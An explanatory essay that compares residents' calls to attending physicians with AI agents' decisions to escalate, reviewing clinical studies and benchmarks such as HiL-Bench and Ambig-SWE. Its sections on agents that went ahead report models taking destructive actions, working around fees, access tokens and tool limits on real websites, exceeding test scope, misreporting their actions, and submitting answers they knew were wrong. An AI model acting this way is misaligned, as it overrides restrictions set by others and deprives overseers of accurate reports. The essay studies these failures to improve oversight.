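A hospital can list the events that require a resident to call, but it can also require a call at a set time. *Strategies for Effective On-Call Supervision for Internal Medicine Residents* (Farnan, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) bases its guidance on interviews with 44 attendings and 46 residents, apparently the same Chicago interviews that Choo and colleagues analysed. The residency programme already required residents to contact the attending at least once a night about new patients.

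The guidance consists of two acronyms, SUPERB for attendings and SAFETY for residents. Under SUPERB, attendings set expectations about when to call, treat uncertainty as a reason for contact, plan a time to talk, stay easy to reach, reassure residents, and balance supervision with independence. Under SAFETY, residents seek advice early and call about active clinical decisions, uncertainty, end-of-life or legal matters, and transfers or discharges. They also call for help with the hospital's hierarchy, such as when another department does not respond.

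Residents and attendings stressed different parts of this advice. In interviews, 35 residents and 15 attendings mentioned reassurance that it is always acceptable to call, while nine residents and 19 attendings mentioned calling early. This fits the earlier evidence that attendings are often more willing to take a call than residents expect.

Residents don't have to justify a planned call. One attending told residents to expect a page between 9 and 10 p.m., and a resident could mention a doubt during that call that seemed too small for a separate one. But a planned call helps only with problems that have appeared by then. One resident was nervous about a patient whose sodium level had risen quickly, but did not call the attending because it was 1 or 2 in the morning. The resident would have called at 8 p.m. The patient turned out to be fine.

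The Harvard list would have required a call that night, because a trainee's concern was reason enough. This item reintroduces judgement, since only the resident knows whether they are worried, but it lets the resident wake someone without first showing that the patient is in danger.

Even a simple requirement does not guarantee a call. In slides posted online by ACOI, an association of US osteopathic internists, Farnan reports that 91% of residents and 81% of attendings at the same hospital said they were in contact at least once per call night. The two groups agreed that a few events called for immediate notification: a transfer from the ward to intensive care, a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and an invasive procedure that a resident performs personally. A list limited to those events would probably irritate few people, but it would omit many problems that residents need help with.

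Farnan and colleagues found the acronyms useful as a memory aid in a pilot but did not test whether the guidance made patients safer.

### When the attending comes anyway

A hospital could have attendings join more of the residents' work instead of relying on residents to call. Finn and colleagues tested this in a 2018 randomised trial with 22 attendings on a general medical service. Each attending worked under two arrangements in random order, joining the residents' rounds on patients already in the hospital in one and staying available but away from those rounds in the other.

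Among 1,259 patients, the researchers counted 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the attending present and 107.6 without. The rate was about 15% lower with the attending, but the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.21). The effect on residents was much clearer. Only 58% of senior residents felt autonomous when the attending joined the round, compared with 97% when the attending stayed away. First-year residents spoke less when the attending was there, and 72% felt autonomous, compared with 91% without the attending.

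Closer supervision may still be useful, because a 15% reduction in errors would be worth having and the trial may have been too small to confirm it. Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor in Utah who summarised the trial, notes that it took place at a single centre whose programme emphasised residents' autonomy. Residents there may have been better than most at working alone, or more annoyed by supervision.

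The result counts more against routine attendance than against call lists. Patients on a morning round usually have a plan already, and the attendings in the trial were available under both arrangements. With a call list, residents call the attending when a patient's condition changes or a risky step is coming, which is when another opinion is most likely to change the plan. They work on their own for the rest of the night. But Finn's results are a reason for hospitals to keep their lists short, since residents lost much of their sense of independence without a clear gain in safety.

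### What should make an agent stop

The closest equivalent of a call list for an agent is a rule that a person must confirm certain actions before the agent takes them. Developers have to choose which actions the rule covers, and the agent's confidence alone is a poor basis for that choice.

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's storage and finds a folder that nobody has opened for six years. The agent is 99% sure that the folder is useless. If it archives the folder and is wrong, someone will lose a few minutes. If it permanently deletes the folder and is wrong, the company could lose records that it must keep by law. Because nobody could undo that mistake, 99% may fall below the escalation threshold for deletion.

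An agent can have good evidence for an action and still lack permission to take it. Suppose the agent has found written proof that the folder is useless, but the folder belongs to another department. More evidence about the contents will not help, because the agent's user has no right to delete it either. Buying a dataset, sending an email in the user's name and publishing a document can raise the same problem, even when they would help with the task.

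Doctors also call when they lack the authority to make a decision alone. Farnan and colleagues found that end-of-life and legal issues came up as a reason to contact the attending in 46 interviews, compared with 40 for uncertainty about a patient's care. Even a resident who knows exactly what will happen to a dying patient should not change the goals of care alone.

Permission can also make a stop unnecessary. If the user owns a folder, names it and asks the agent to delete it, asking for confirmation mostly repeats a question the user has already answered. Confirmation becomes useful again if the agent learns something the user may not know, such as that the folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts. A rule that requires confirmation for every deletion treats both cases the same, but it is easy to enforce.

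### Agents that went ahead

Developers have begun to test whether agents take destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises results that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. On one test, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In another test, which used Claude Code, the testers wrote the start of the model's response and let the model continue. Mythos Preview then behaved destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

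The newer model did better on both tests, but the gap between 0.8% and 18–25% suggests that whether a model stops depends heavily on how the test is set up. A model that would not start a dangerous cleanup may continue one that already seems to be under way. Real agents can end up in the same position after many steps, so testing only whether they would start is not enough.

Anthropic's monitoring also found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. That could still be many incidents, since 0.01% of ten million responses is a thousand.

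Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes incidents on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. It also got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier that year.

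Better awareness of its own uncertainty would probably not have prevented most of these actions. A fee or a blocked page is hard to miss, and Claude responded by looking for another way through. Similarly, a resident might order a controlled drug under a colleague's login after the pharmacy system refused the order. The resident might even be right about the drug. Claude lacked the habit of treating a restriction as someone else's decision, possibly made for a good reason.

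Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how often an agent behaves this way in one situation, which a collection of incidents cannot show. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

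The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally released models were off, so the 21% figure is weak evidence about everyday use. It still shows why developers need to separate access from permission, just as a resident whose pass may open every ward is not authorised to treat every patient.

In September 2026, OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, an earlier model than the GPT-6.2 Astra that Artificial Analysis tested in November, and shelved it before release. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead without asking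 the user's permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also reports that the model went beyond its original task without checking back.

These two faults are worse together. A supervisor can correct an agent that oversteps and then admits it, just as an attending can deal with a resident who reports an unauthorised procedure the next morning. If the agent also gives a false account of its actions, the supervisor may never learn that it overstepped. GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so its greater skill did not make it more restrained.

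### Stops that do not depend on the agent

An agent that works around restrictions may also ignore an instruction to ask first. Developers can build the stop into the surrounding software so that it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which checks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

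Software can hold an agent's action whenever the classifier detects it, but the classifier can miss an unusual attempt or block something harmless. Hospitals have no check quite as strong, since a resident can ignore a pocket card and the attending may not find out until morning. Anthropic checked transcripts of its recent tests and found no case in which a model broke out of a properly enclosed environment to reach outside systems it was not supposed to reach. Models did use mistakes in how people had configured the enclosures, but none of this compromised an outside system.

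A developer can also remove the dangerous option. After the incidents on real websites, Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). An agent without a connection cannot submit a form to a real agency, whatever it decides. However, the company also cannot see how the agent behaves on live websites, and most customers could not accept the same limit for an agent whose job is to use the web.

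### What a list leaves out

Rules are most useful when the person or agent doesn't realise that help is needed. If the patient with the unnoticed blood clot needs intensive care, a list requires the resident to call the attending, who may question the diagnosis of pneumonia. But many listed events happen only after the patient has become much worse. The military hospital's list gets the attending involved slightly sooner, since residents must call when they are considering a transfer, not only when they have arranged one.

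A list can include only the dangers its writers thought of. The resident with the sodium problem had a real worry that matched no specific event on the list. Agents face an even wider range of situations, because the same agent may edit code in the morning and book travel in the afternoon. A rule about deleting files does not stop an agent from overwriting them with blank ones.

Rules and judgement can each catch harmful actions that the other misses, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a month, ten of which would do serious harm. The software requires approval for 100 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and a person refuses those eight. Without any rule, the agent would stop itself before five of the ten.

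| Protection | Harmful actions that go ahead | Needless requests caused by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's judgement only | 5 | 0 |
| The rule only | 2 | 92 |
| Both | 1 | 92 |

The developer could extend the rule to catch the last two harmful actions. If that meant requiring approval for 400 more actions, the person would have to read 490 needless requests instead of 92. People who receive that many may start approving them without looking, and the rule would then protect less than the table suggests. A better agent could remove the remaining risk with far fewer needless requests by recognising the unlisted dangers itself.

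The bottom row of the table is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the agent recognises unlisted dangers as often as listed ones. A danger the developers didn't foresee may be just as hard for the agent to recognise. The rule could also weaken the agent's judgement. An agent that has learned to stop only when the software forces it to may treat the absence of a block as permission, and then two harmful actions go ahead instead of one. Residents with a call list might do the same if they came to see everything outside it as their own responsibility.

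The people who write such rules for hospitals do not rely on them alone. CRICO (2026), the malpractice insurer of the Harvard hospitals, still advises supervisors to make it easy for residents to raise concerns. Developers could add a similar catch-all to an agent's list of actions that need approval, telling it to ask whenever a step seems to go beyond what the user wanted. The software can block a deletion but cannot enforce this instruction, so the instruction's value depends on whether the agent can recognize such steps.

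## Measuring over-asking and under-asking

An agent or resident deciding when to ask for help can ask unnecessarily or fail to ask when help is needed, and a good test has to count both mistakes. Every case has one of four outcomes, depending on whether help was needed and whether the agent or resident asked for it.

| | Asks for help | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Help needed | Justified request | Under-asking |
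| Help not needed | Over-asking | Justified independence |

Counting requests is not enough to fill in this table. Suppose two residents each see 100 patients, ten of whom need the attending's help, and each resident calls the attending about ten patients. The first resident calls about the ten who need help, while the second calls about ten who don't. They make the same number of calls, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 20, by calling needlessly about ten patients and failing to call about the ten who needed help. To tell the residents apart, someone has to determine which patients needed help without relying on whether the resident called.

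It is hard to tell on a ward whether a resident needed to call for help. With an AI agent, researchers can ensure in advance that help is needed by taking a task that models can already complete and removing a fact required to complete it.

### Tasks with something missing

Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built HiL-Bench this way and released it in April 2026. The test, which includes the "quick pit stop" question, has 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks. Trained annotators put 1,131 gaps into the tasks, with three to five in most of them. The researchers call these gaps blockers because an agent cannot close them without asking a person. About 42% are missing facts, such as what makes a school "overcrowded". About 36% are ambiguities, such as which years count as the early days of a website. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both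 middle-aged and geriatric.

An agent must not be able to guess its way past a blocker. The researchers therefore rejected gaps with a conventional answer, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer would fill those in correctly. They also checked that each task required help and that help was enough to complete it. Models had to fail at least 95% of the time when they had nobody to ask, and at least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time when given every answer.

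Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the person who answers the agent's questions. If a question is about one of the blockers listed for the task, the model returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". When the researchers compared its decisions with human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it had accepted 91% of the relevant questions.

Agents discover most blockers only during the work. To confirm this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks but did not let it look at the databases. It could still ask questions, but it resolved only 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had full access. Contradictions were the least affected, since both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself. HiL-Bench resembles a night on call in this respect, because a resident also discovers many problems by examining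 the patient rather than by reading the handover notes.

### How Ask-F1 works

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant to a blocker. Recall is the share of the blockers that the agent resolved by asking. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

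A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so an agent that asks hundreds of pointless questions scores poorly even if it eventually asks about every blocker.

Suppose two agents each face a task with five blockers. The first asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different blocker. Its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The second asks one question that resolves a blocker and guesses how to handle the other four. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 20%, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

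The second agent scores more than twice as high, although it leaves four gaps open and the first leaves only one. Whether it should score higher depends on how harmful an open gap is. Suppose each question takes one unit of the user's effort and each open gap does ten units of harm. Effort and harm then total 50 + 10 = 60 units for the first agent and 1 + 40 = 41 for the second, so the second is better. If each open gap does 30 units of harm, the totals are 80 and 121, so the first is better. Each agent's Ask-F1 score is the same in both cases.

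Ask-F1 also gives every gap equal weight. Suppose four of the five gaps concern the wording of a report and the fifth concerns which customers' records to delete. An agent that asks one good question about each of the first four and guesses about the records scores 89%. An agent that asks only about the records scores 33%, but most companies would prefer it.

Ask-F1 also implies a threshold for asking. If each relevant question resolves a different blocker, the score equals twice the number of resolved blockers divided by the number of questions plus the number of blockers. One more question therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being relevant is more than half the agent's current score. An agent scoring 40%, for example, gains from any question with more than a 20% chance of being relevant. This threshold depends on how well the agent has done so far, not on how serious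 a mistake would be.

These faults matter little within HiL-Bench, where missing any one blocker should make the whole task fail. They matter more if a company uses the score to choose an agent for real work, or if developers train a model on it, as Trinh and colleagues did.

### Results from spring 2026

The table shows the results for the four models in the main experiment. A model solves a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

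| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
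| GPT-5.4, coding | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |

The models solved 86–91% of database tasks when they had full information and 5–39% when they had to ask for it. On coding tasks, the share solved fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

The drop is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of resolving each blocker in a database task, independently of the others, it would resolve all four blockers of a typical task in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks. It actually solved 39%. The questions it failed to ask could therefore account for most of its failures, even if it had no trouble writing database queries.

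An agent can have a higher Ask-F1 than another and still finish fewer tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far fewer tasks. It scored higher because of its precision, which saves the user time, but only recall helps an agent get past blockers.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that coding was harder because models know so many common programming patterns that they guess confidently, whereas gaps in a database's private business rules are easier to notice. If they are right, broad knowledge can make an agent worse at noticing missing information, much as familiarity with pneumonia can keep a resident from suspecting a clot.

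### Why the models failed

The researchers had a language model sort more than 3,600 records of failed attempts by cause. The GPT models mostly failed because they acted on false beliefs, and they asked fewer than two questions per task. When GPT-5.4 was asked to find mentorship badges in a database, it searched for badges of any kind. In another task, the model wrote a query that used a column for economic resilience, even though the documentation stated that no such column existed.

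On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, more than any other model, but only about a third were relevant. On coding tasks, it asked 2.7.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length and often noticed that something was wrong, but did not always act on it. The researchers found that in 45% of the failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made up information, it had recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

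This figure rests on only 20 failures, all on database tasks, from runs in which Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, it still submitted an answer it had reason to think was wrong in eight of 20 such failures (40%). The other models did so in 29–35% of theirs, so Claude's rate was not much higher. But Claude was the only model that wrote outright that a task was impossible before submitting a result.

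The GPT models resembled a resident who is sure of the wrong diagnosis and sees no reason to call. Claude was more like a resident who is worried but carries on without calling. An instruction to report any doubt might help Claude, but it would do little for a model that is confident in a wrong answer.

### Newer models and everyday software

Scores have since risen a great deal. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' online ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 62.0%. The figures are unlabelled, but they appear to be the share of tasks solved across both domains when the model has to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged about 80% when the researchers supplied every answer, so the best models in December did about as well by asking.

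The rise is probably smaller than a comparison with the original paper suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24% of all tasks in the paper but scored 38.3% on the ranking, which suggests that something in the test or the scoring changed. Still, Claude Fable 5.2 scored twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on the same ranking. We can't tell from the single score whether newer models also ask fewer needless questions.

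All of these models ran in the same research software, whose instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it cannot resolve something. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in May, tested agents in the software that customers use. With normal settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Some of the products discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had started work.

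The researchers then rewrote the instructions and added a separate tool for asking. Codex rose to 53% but Claude Code only to 15%. Codex responded to blunt demands, such as a warning that it would fail if it did not ask, and went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt. Claude Code responded better when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from existing code. A HiL-Bench result therefore applies to a specific combination of model, software and instructions, and wording that works for one company's agent may not work for another's.

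Doctors are sensitive to wording too. In *Page Me if You Need Me*, about half the residents said they would rarely or never call an attending who had left with those words. Of the nine phrases in the survey, only an explicit request to hear about every admission or major change made residents significantly more likely to say they would call. Both results suggest that a vague invitation is not enough. But Codex's extra questions led to more finished tasks, while the survey measured only intentions.

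### What a simulated person leaves out

Llama 3.3 70B is a convenient substitute for a person because it answers at once, never gets annoyed and always has the right answer. But it rejects broad questions, which HiL-Bench counts as irrelevant. If an agent said "something about this request seems off", a real colleague might ask what it had found, and the two could work out the problem together. HiL-Bench therefore probably understates how much help an agent could get from a patient expert, though it may overstate how much it would get from a busy one.

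Simulated users that answer more freely bring other problems. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, a language model plays users with different personalities. Of the model's answers to agents' questions, 78% added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored about half as well as the others (0.14 against 0.29). An agent in that test can ask a sensible question and score lower because of the reply.

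*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) uses a simulated user, based on records of real coding sessions, who starts with incomplete instructions, reviews the agent's work and asks for changes. With this user, the strongest models solved about half as many tasks as they did with complete instructions. Failure to get information from the user was rarely the only cause. The agents also forgot requirements and introduced bugs as they received more feedback.

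### Why a test needs complete tasks

A more serious weakness is that every HiL-Bench task contains gaps. Precision penalises irrelevant questions, but the agent never gets a task that needs no questions. An agent that always started with a few sensible questions could score well even if it couldn't tell a complete request from an incomplete one.

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are incomplete, and the agent asks for help with 80% of the incomplete tasks and 20% of the complete ones. It would make 80 requests on incomplete tasks and 180 on complete ones, so 69% of its requests would be needless. A test made up only of incomplete tasks would measure the 80% rate but would not reveal the 180 needless requests.

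In an earlier study, *I Need Help! Evaluating LLM’s Ability to Ask for Users’ Support*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) weighed how much a user's help improved a model's database queries against the burden on the user. Many models struggled to recognise when they needed help unless they got outside feedback on their work.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether agents refrain from asking questions when they have enough information. The researchers took 500 real software problems that human reviewers had judged complete and had a language model write a vague summary of each. Agents received either the full problem or the summary, at random, and could ask questions. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking. In the table, "needless" is the share of full problems on which the agent asked, and "missed" is the share of summaries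 on which it did not.

| Model | Needless, neutral wording | Missed, neutral wording | Needless, strong wording | Missed, strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

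With the strong wording, Llama asked about nearly every problem, Qwen asked about none, and each made the right choice only about half the time. Llama would have ranked first if the test had not included complete problems. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the stronger wording mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds, which asking more often could not explain by itself.

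These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the test also has weaknesses. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code first and asked later was scored as having missed the need to ask. The summaries were also much shorter and vaguer than the full problems, which should have made them easy to spot. Some agents solved summarised problems without asking, so a summary did not always mean the agent needed help. HiL-Bench handles that last problem better because of its 5% check, but *Ambig-SWE* is the better test of restraint.

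In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) made the two versions of each task harder to tell apart. They paired 112 data-analysis tasks with ambiguous twins. In one original, the agent must predict "count" in bicycle-sharing data. In its twin, the agent must predict "value", which could refer to either of two neutrally named columns. When the agents had no way to ask, they built their predictions on the wrong column in 39–63% of such tasks, roughly what a coin toss would give. They rarely mentioned the ambiguity in their final answers.

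The researchers then let agents ask one question, under either permissive or cautious instructions about asking. Cautious instructions worked well for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the column was unclear. It asked a question on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and on none of the complete ones. But when the missing information was how the researchers would score the predictions, the same kind of instruction stopped most agents from asking, and GPT-5.4 asked on none of those tasks. Permissive instructions restored many useful questions but also led to needless ones. No combination of model and instructions worked well for both kinds of missing information.

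Prompting can make an agent more or less ready to ask, but to reduce both over-asking and under-asking, the agent must distinguish tasks that need a question from tasks that don't. A single rate of asking can mislead because it doesn't measure this ability. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a training method, compares how often agents ask about vague instructions with how often they correctly judge whether to ask, across both vague and complete instructions. Some agents with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how accurately they judged whether to ask.

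Most of the needless questions in *Ambig-DS* did not reflect sensible caution. When the choice of column was at stake, 88% of those Claude Haiku 4.5 asked were about style. *PersonaCUABench*, which covers more recent models, also found many needless questions. Of the 609 questions agents asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. Yet agents rarely asked on information tasks, where most omissions occurred. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

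In office work, an agent may also act before it asks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 45 ambiguous tasks and 156 clear ones, involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one ambiguous task, a user wants to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two with that subject. The models were instructed to ask if a request was ambiguous, but they made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on the ambiguous tasks. The rate ranged from 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62% for DeepSeek V3.2. On the clear tasks, the models made an unauthorised change in 8.4% of runs.

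The models went ahead in 11% of ambiguous runs when the items stood alone, but in 76% when the items belonged to an email thread, a recurring meeting or a similar structure. A developer who tested only standalone items would overestimate the models' caution.

How a study defines a question also affects the count. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only an explicit request to the user for information, approval or permission that the task needs. Doubts in the agent's private reasoning do not count, and neither does stopping without an answer. By this definition, the Claude runs that recognised a problem and submitted anyway would count as not asking. *LHAW* (2026) separately marks questions that repeat an earlier one, questions about information already in the task, and sets of three or more questions that bring too little improvement for their number. A developer would learn more about what to fix from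 those categories than from a single precision figure.

Ask-F1 also gives the same credit for a question asked before the first step as for one asked after hours of wasted work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) records when agents ask as well as whether they do. On office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked its first question on average 43% of the way through its work, and Claude halfway through. An agent may have to ask late if the gap appears late, so a fair score would measure the delay from when the agent could have noticed it.

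### Counting residents' calls

None of the clinical studies described here fills in all four boxes of the table for residents. Records of night work often cover calls other than the ones residents make to attendings. In *Patient severity matters for night-shift workload for internal medicine residents in Taiwan*, for example, nurses recorded their own calls to residents.

Australian doctors in their first six months of family medicine training ask a supervisor for help in 11% of consultations, and more advanced trainees ask less often, according to *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training* (Sturman, Tapley and colleagues, 2020). Without a measure of how often trainees needed help, it is unclear whether the advanced trainees asked less because they had learned more or because they had become more reluctant to ask.

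Even calls that people make can go uncounted. Shanley and Thomas (2021), in *Audit of methods used to contact the duty doctor*, checked how staff reached the doctor on call at a British psychiatric unit. Calls through the switchboard left a record, but calls straight to an extension did not. Residents can also ask a colleague in the corridor without leaving a record.

When a resident doesn't call for help, the omission usually goes unnoticed unless something goes wrong. *Coress feedback*, a collection of surgical incident reports, describes a trainee who misidentified a patient's anatomy during an urgent operation and did not ask for help. If the trainee had guessed correctly, the failure to ask would probably not have been reported. Counts of missed calls based on incident reports therefore leave out lucky guesses, which HiL-Bench was designed to prevent.

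The Harvard surgical study avoided this problem by starting from a list of critical events instead of a list of calls. In Ask-F1 terms, the residents' recall was about 68% before the call list and 98% after it. But the researchers did not count calls about anything else, so the residents' precision is unknown.

Radiology makes it possible to find the right answer for every case, not only the critical ones. At a large hospital in Nottingham, residents write provisional reports on overnight scans, and a consultant (the British equivalent of an attending) reviews almost all of them the next morning. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 993 scans from three weeks in 2022. Consultants disagreed with the resident on 144 of them (14.5%), and 56 of the disagreements (5.6% of all scans) could have changed the patient's treatment.

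Dean and colleagues did not analyse calls for help. If residents had also marked the scans they wanted to discuss overnight, the researchers could have filled in the whole table. For example, if residents had marked 100 scans, including 20 of the 56 with a serious disagreement, their precision would have been 20% and their recall 36%. Their actual recall might well have been low, because in 45 of the 56 the resident had not mentioned the finding, and a resident who does not see a problem has little reason to ask about it.

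The morning review is an imperfect check on whether residents should have asked for help, because consultants can be wrong too, and a resident may reasonably ask about a scan that turns out to be as they thought. But it covers cases where nothing obviously went wrong as well as the disasters, and the hospital already does it for the sake of patients.

### Simulated nights on call

In a simulation, educators can decide in advance which patients need a senior doctor, as Trinh and colleagues decided where to put the blockers. *The effect of time constraints on resident performance in pediatric mock scenarios* reports an experiment that timed how soon residents called the hospital's emergency team. Senior residents called sooner than junior ones, but the senior residents' scenarios were more complex and seemed more urgent, so the difference may reflect the cases and not the residents. Giving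 both groups the same scenarios would have shown whether the residents themselves differed.

Tests of residents should also include patients who do not need a senior doctor. The six situations in Loo and colleagues' survey of night calls mostly involved deaths and serious complications, and wherever attendings and residents differed, the attendings wanted more calls than the residents would have made. Such a survey can reveal under-asking but gives residents few chances to over-ask, which is much the same flaw as in HiL-Bench.

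Two training exercises already have a better mixture of cases. In *Development and Implementation of an OSCE for Formative Assessment*, first-year doctors receive three pages at once: a request for a laxative, an agitated patient and a rash from an antibiotic. Eight minutes later, two more arrive, about a potassium supplement and a fever. The doctors must prioritize the pages and respond to each. The cases in *Confidence-building in a collaborative, multidisciplinary mock page activity for fourth-year medical students* range from stable through intermediate to critical. Neither exercise was designed to score calls to a senior doctor, but educators could add an attending's phone number and record who calls it, when and about which patient.

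Educators could also borrow the paired tasks from *Ambig-DS*. One resident would get a page about a potassium level of 3.2 in a stable patient, and another would get the same page about a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm. Experienced attendings would agree beforehand on which version justifies a call. With enough pairs, educators could measure both over-asking and under-asking without waiting for anyone to come to harm. Residents who know they are in a simulation may call more readily than they would at 3 a.m. on a real shift, so the results would be most useful for comparing residents with each other or tracking one resident over time.

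Developers of agents could borrow the morning review. They would take a random sample of finished tasks on which the agent asked nothing, and have an expert check whether a question would have changed the result. Like Dean and colleagues, the expert could grade each missed question as minor, significant or major, which would add the information about harm that Ask-F1 lacks. The expert could also check a sample of the questions the agent asked and mark the needless ones. Because expert time is expensive, a developer might sample most heavily from tasks where a wrong guess does the most damage, such as deleting records or sending payments.

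## Whether good escalation carries over to new situations

However carefully educators or developers build a test, residents and agents will later meet situations that were not in it. A good score is useful only if the behaviour behind it carries over to those situations, which researchers call transfer. Suppose a developer trains an agent to ask good questions about a shop's sales database. The agent might then also ask good questions:

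- on new tasks of the same type, such as a sales report that was not in the training
- in a new domain, such as repairing a program
- in a new way, such as emailing a colleague instead of using a question tool
- in real use, where most requests may be complete, people answer slowly and nobody scores the questions

An agent that asks good questions about both databases and programs may still never think to email someone for help, so an experiment is evidence only for the kind of transfer it tested.

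### From one case to the next

For doctors, even a new case of a familiar type tests whether skill transfers. A doctor's performance on one case is a poor guide to their performance on the next, a finding medical educators call case specificity. A resident who manages a heart attack expertly may miss a blocked bowel, because diagnosis depends heavily on knowing the particular disease. Luck also affects how well a doctor does on any single case.

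Examiners deal with this by using many cases. Suppose that residents' scores on any two cases have a correlation of *r*. The reliability of their average over *n* cases, meaning its expected correlation with their average over another *n* similar cases, is

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation between scores on different cases, *r*, is 0.2, a single case has a reliability of 0.2, and it takes 16 cases to reach 0.8. If calls for help are equally case-specific, an attending who has seen one well-judged call knows little about what the resident will do next time. Committees have the same problem when they predict how trainees will cope in situations where no one has observed them.

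Residents might be more consistent across cases at calling for help than at diagnosis. One new doctor in Stewart's interviews always asked for help after having to think about something twice, a habit that could be applied to any disease. But the doctor must know enough about the disease to see that something is odd and think twice. A resident's willingness to call could therefore stay the same from case to case while their ability to notice trouble varies.

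Whether a resident calls also seems to depend on the hour and the supervisor. The Chicago resident who was worried about a patient's sodium level at 1 or 2 a.m. would have called at 8 p.m. One of Stewart's doctors avoided calling a senior known for getting annoyed. These are doctors' own accounts of single episodes, so they show that the hour and the supervisor can matter, but not how much.

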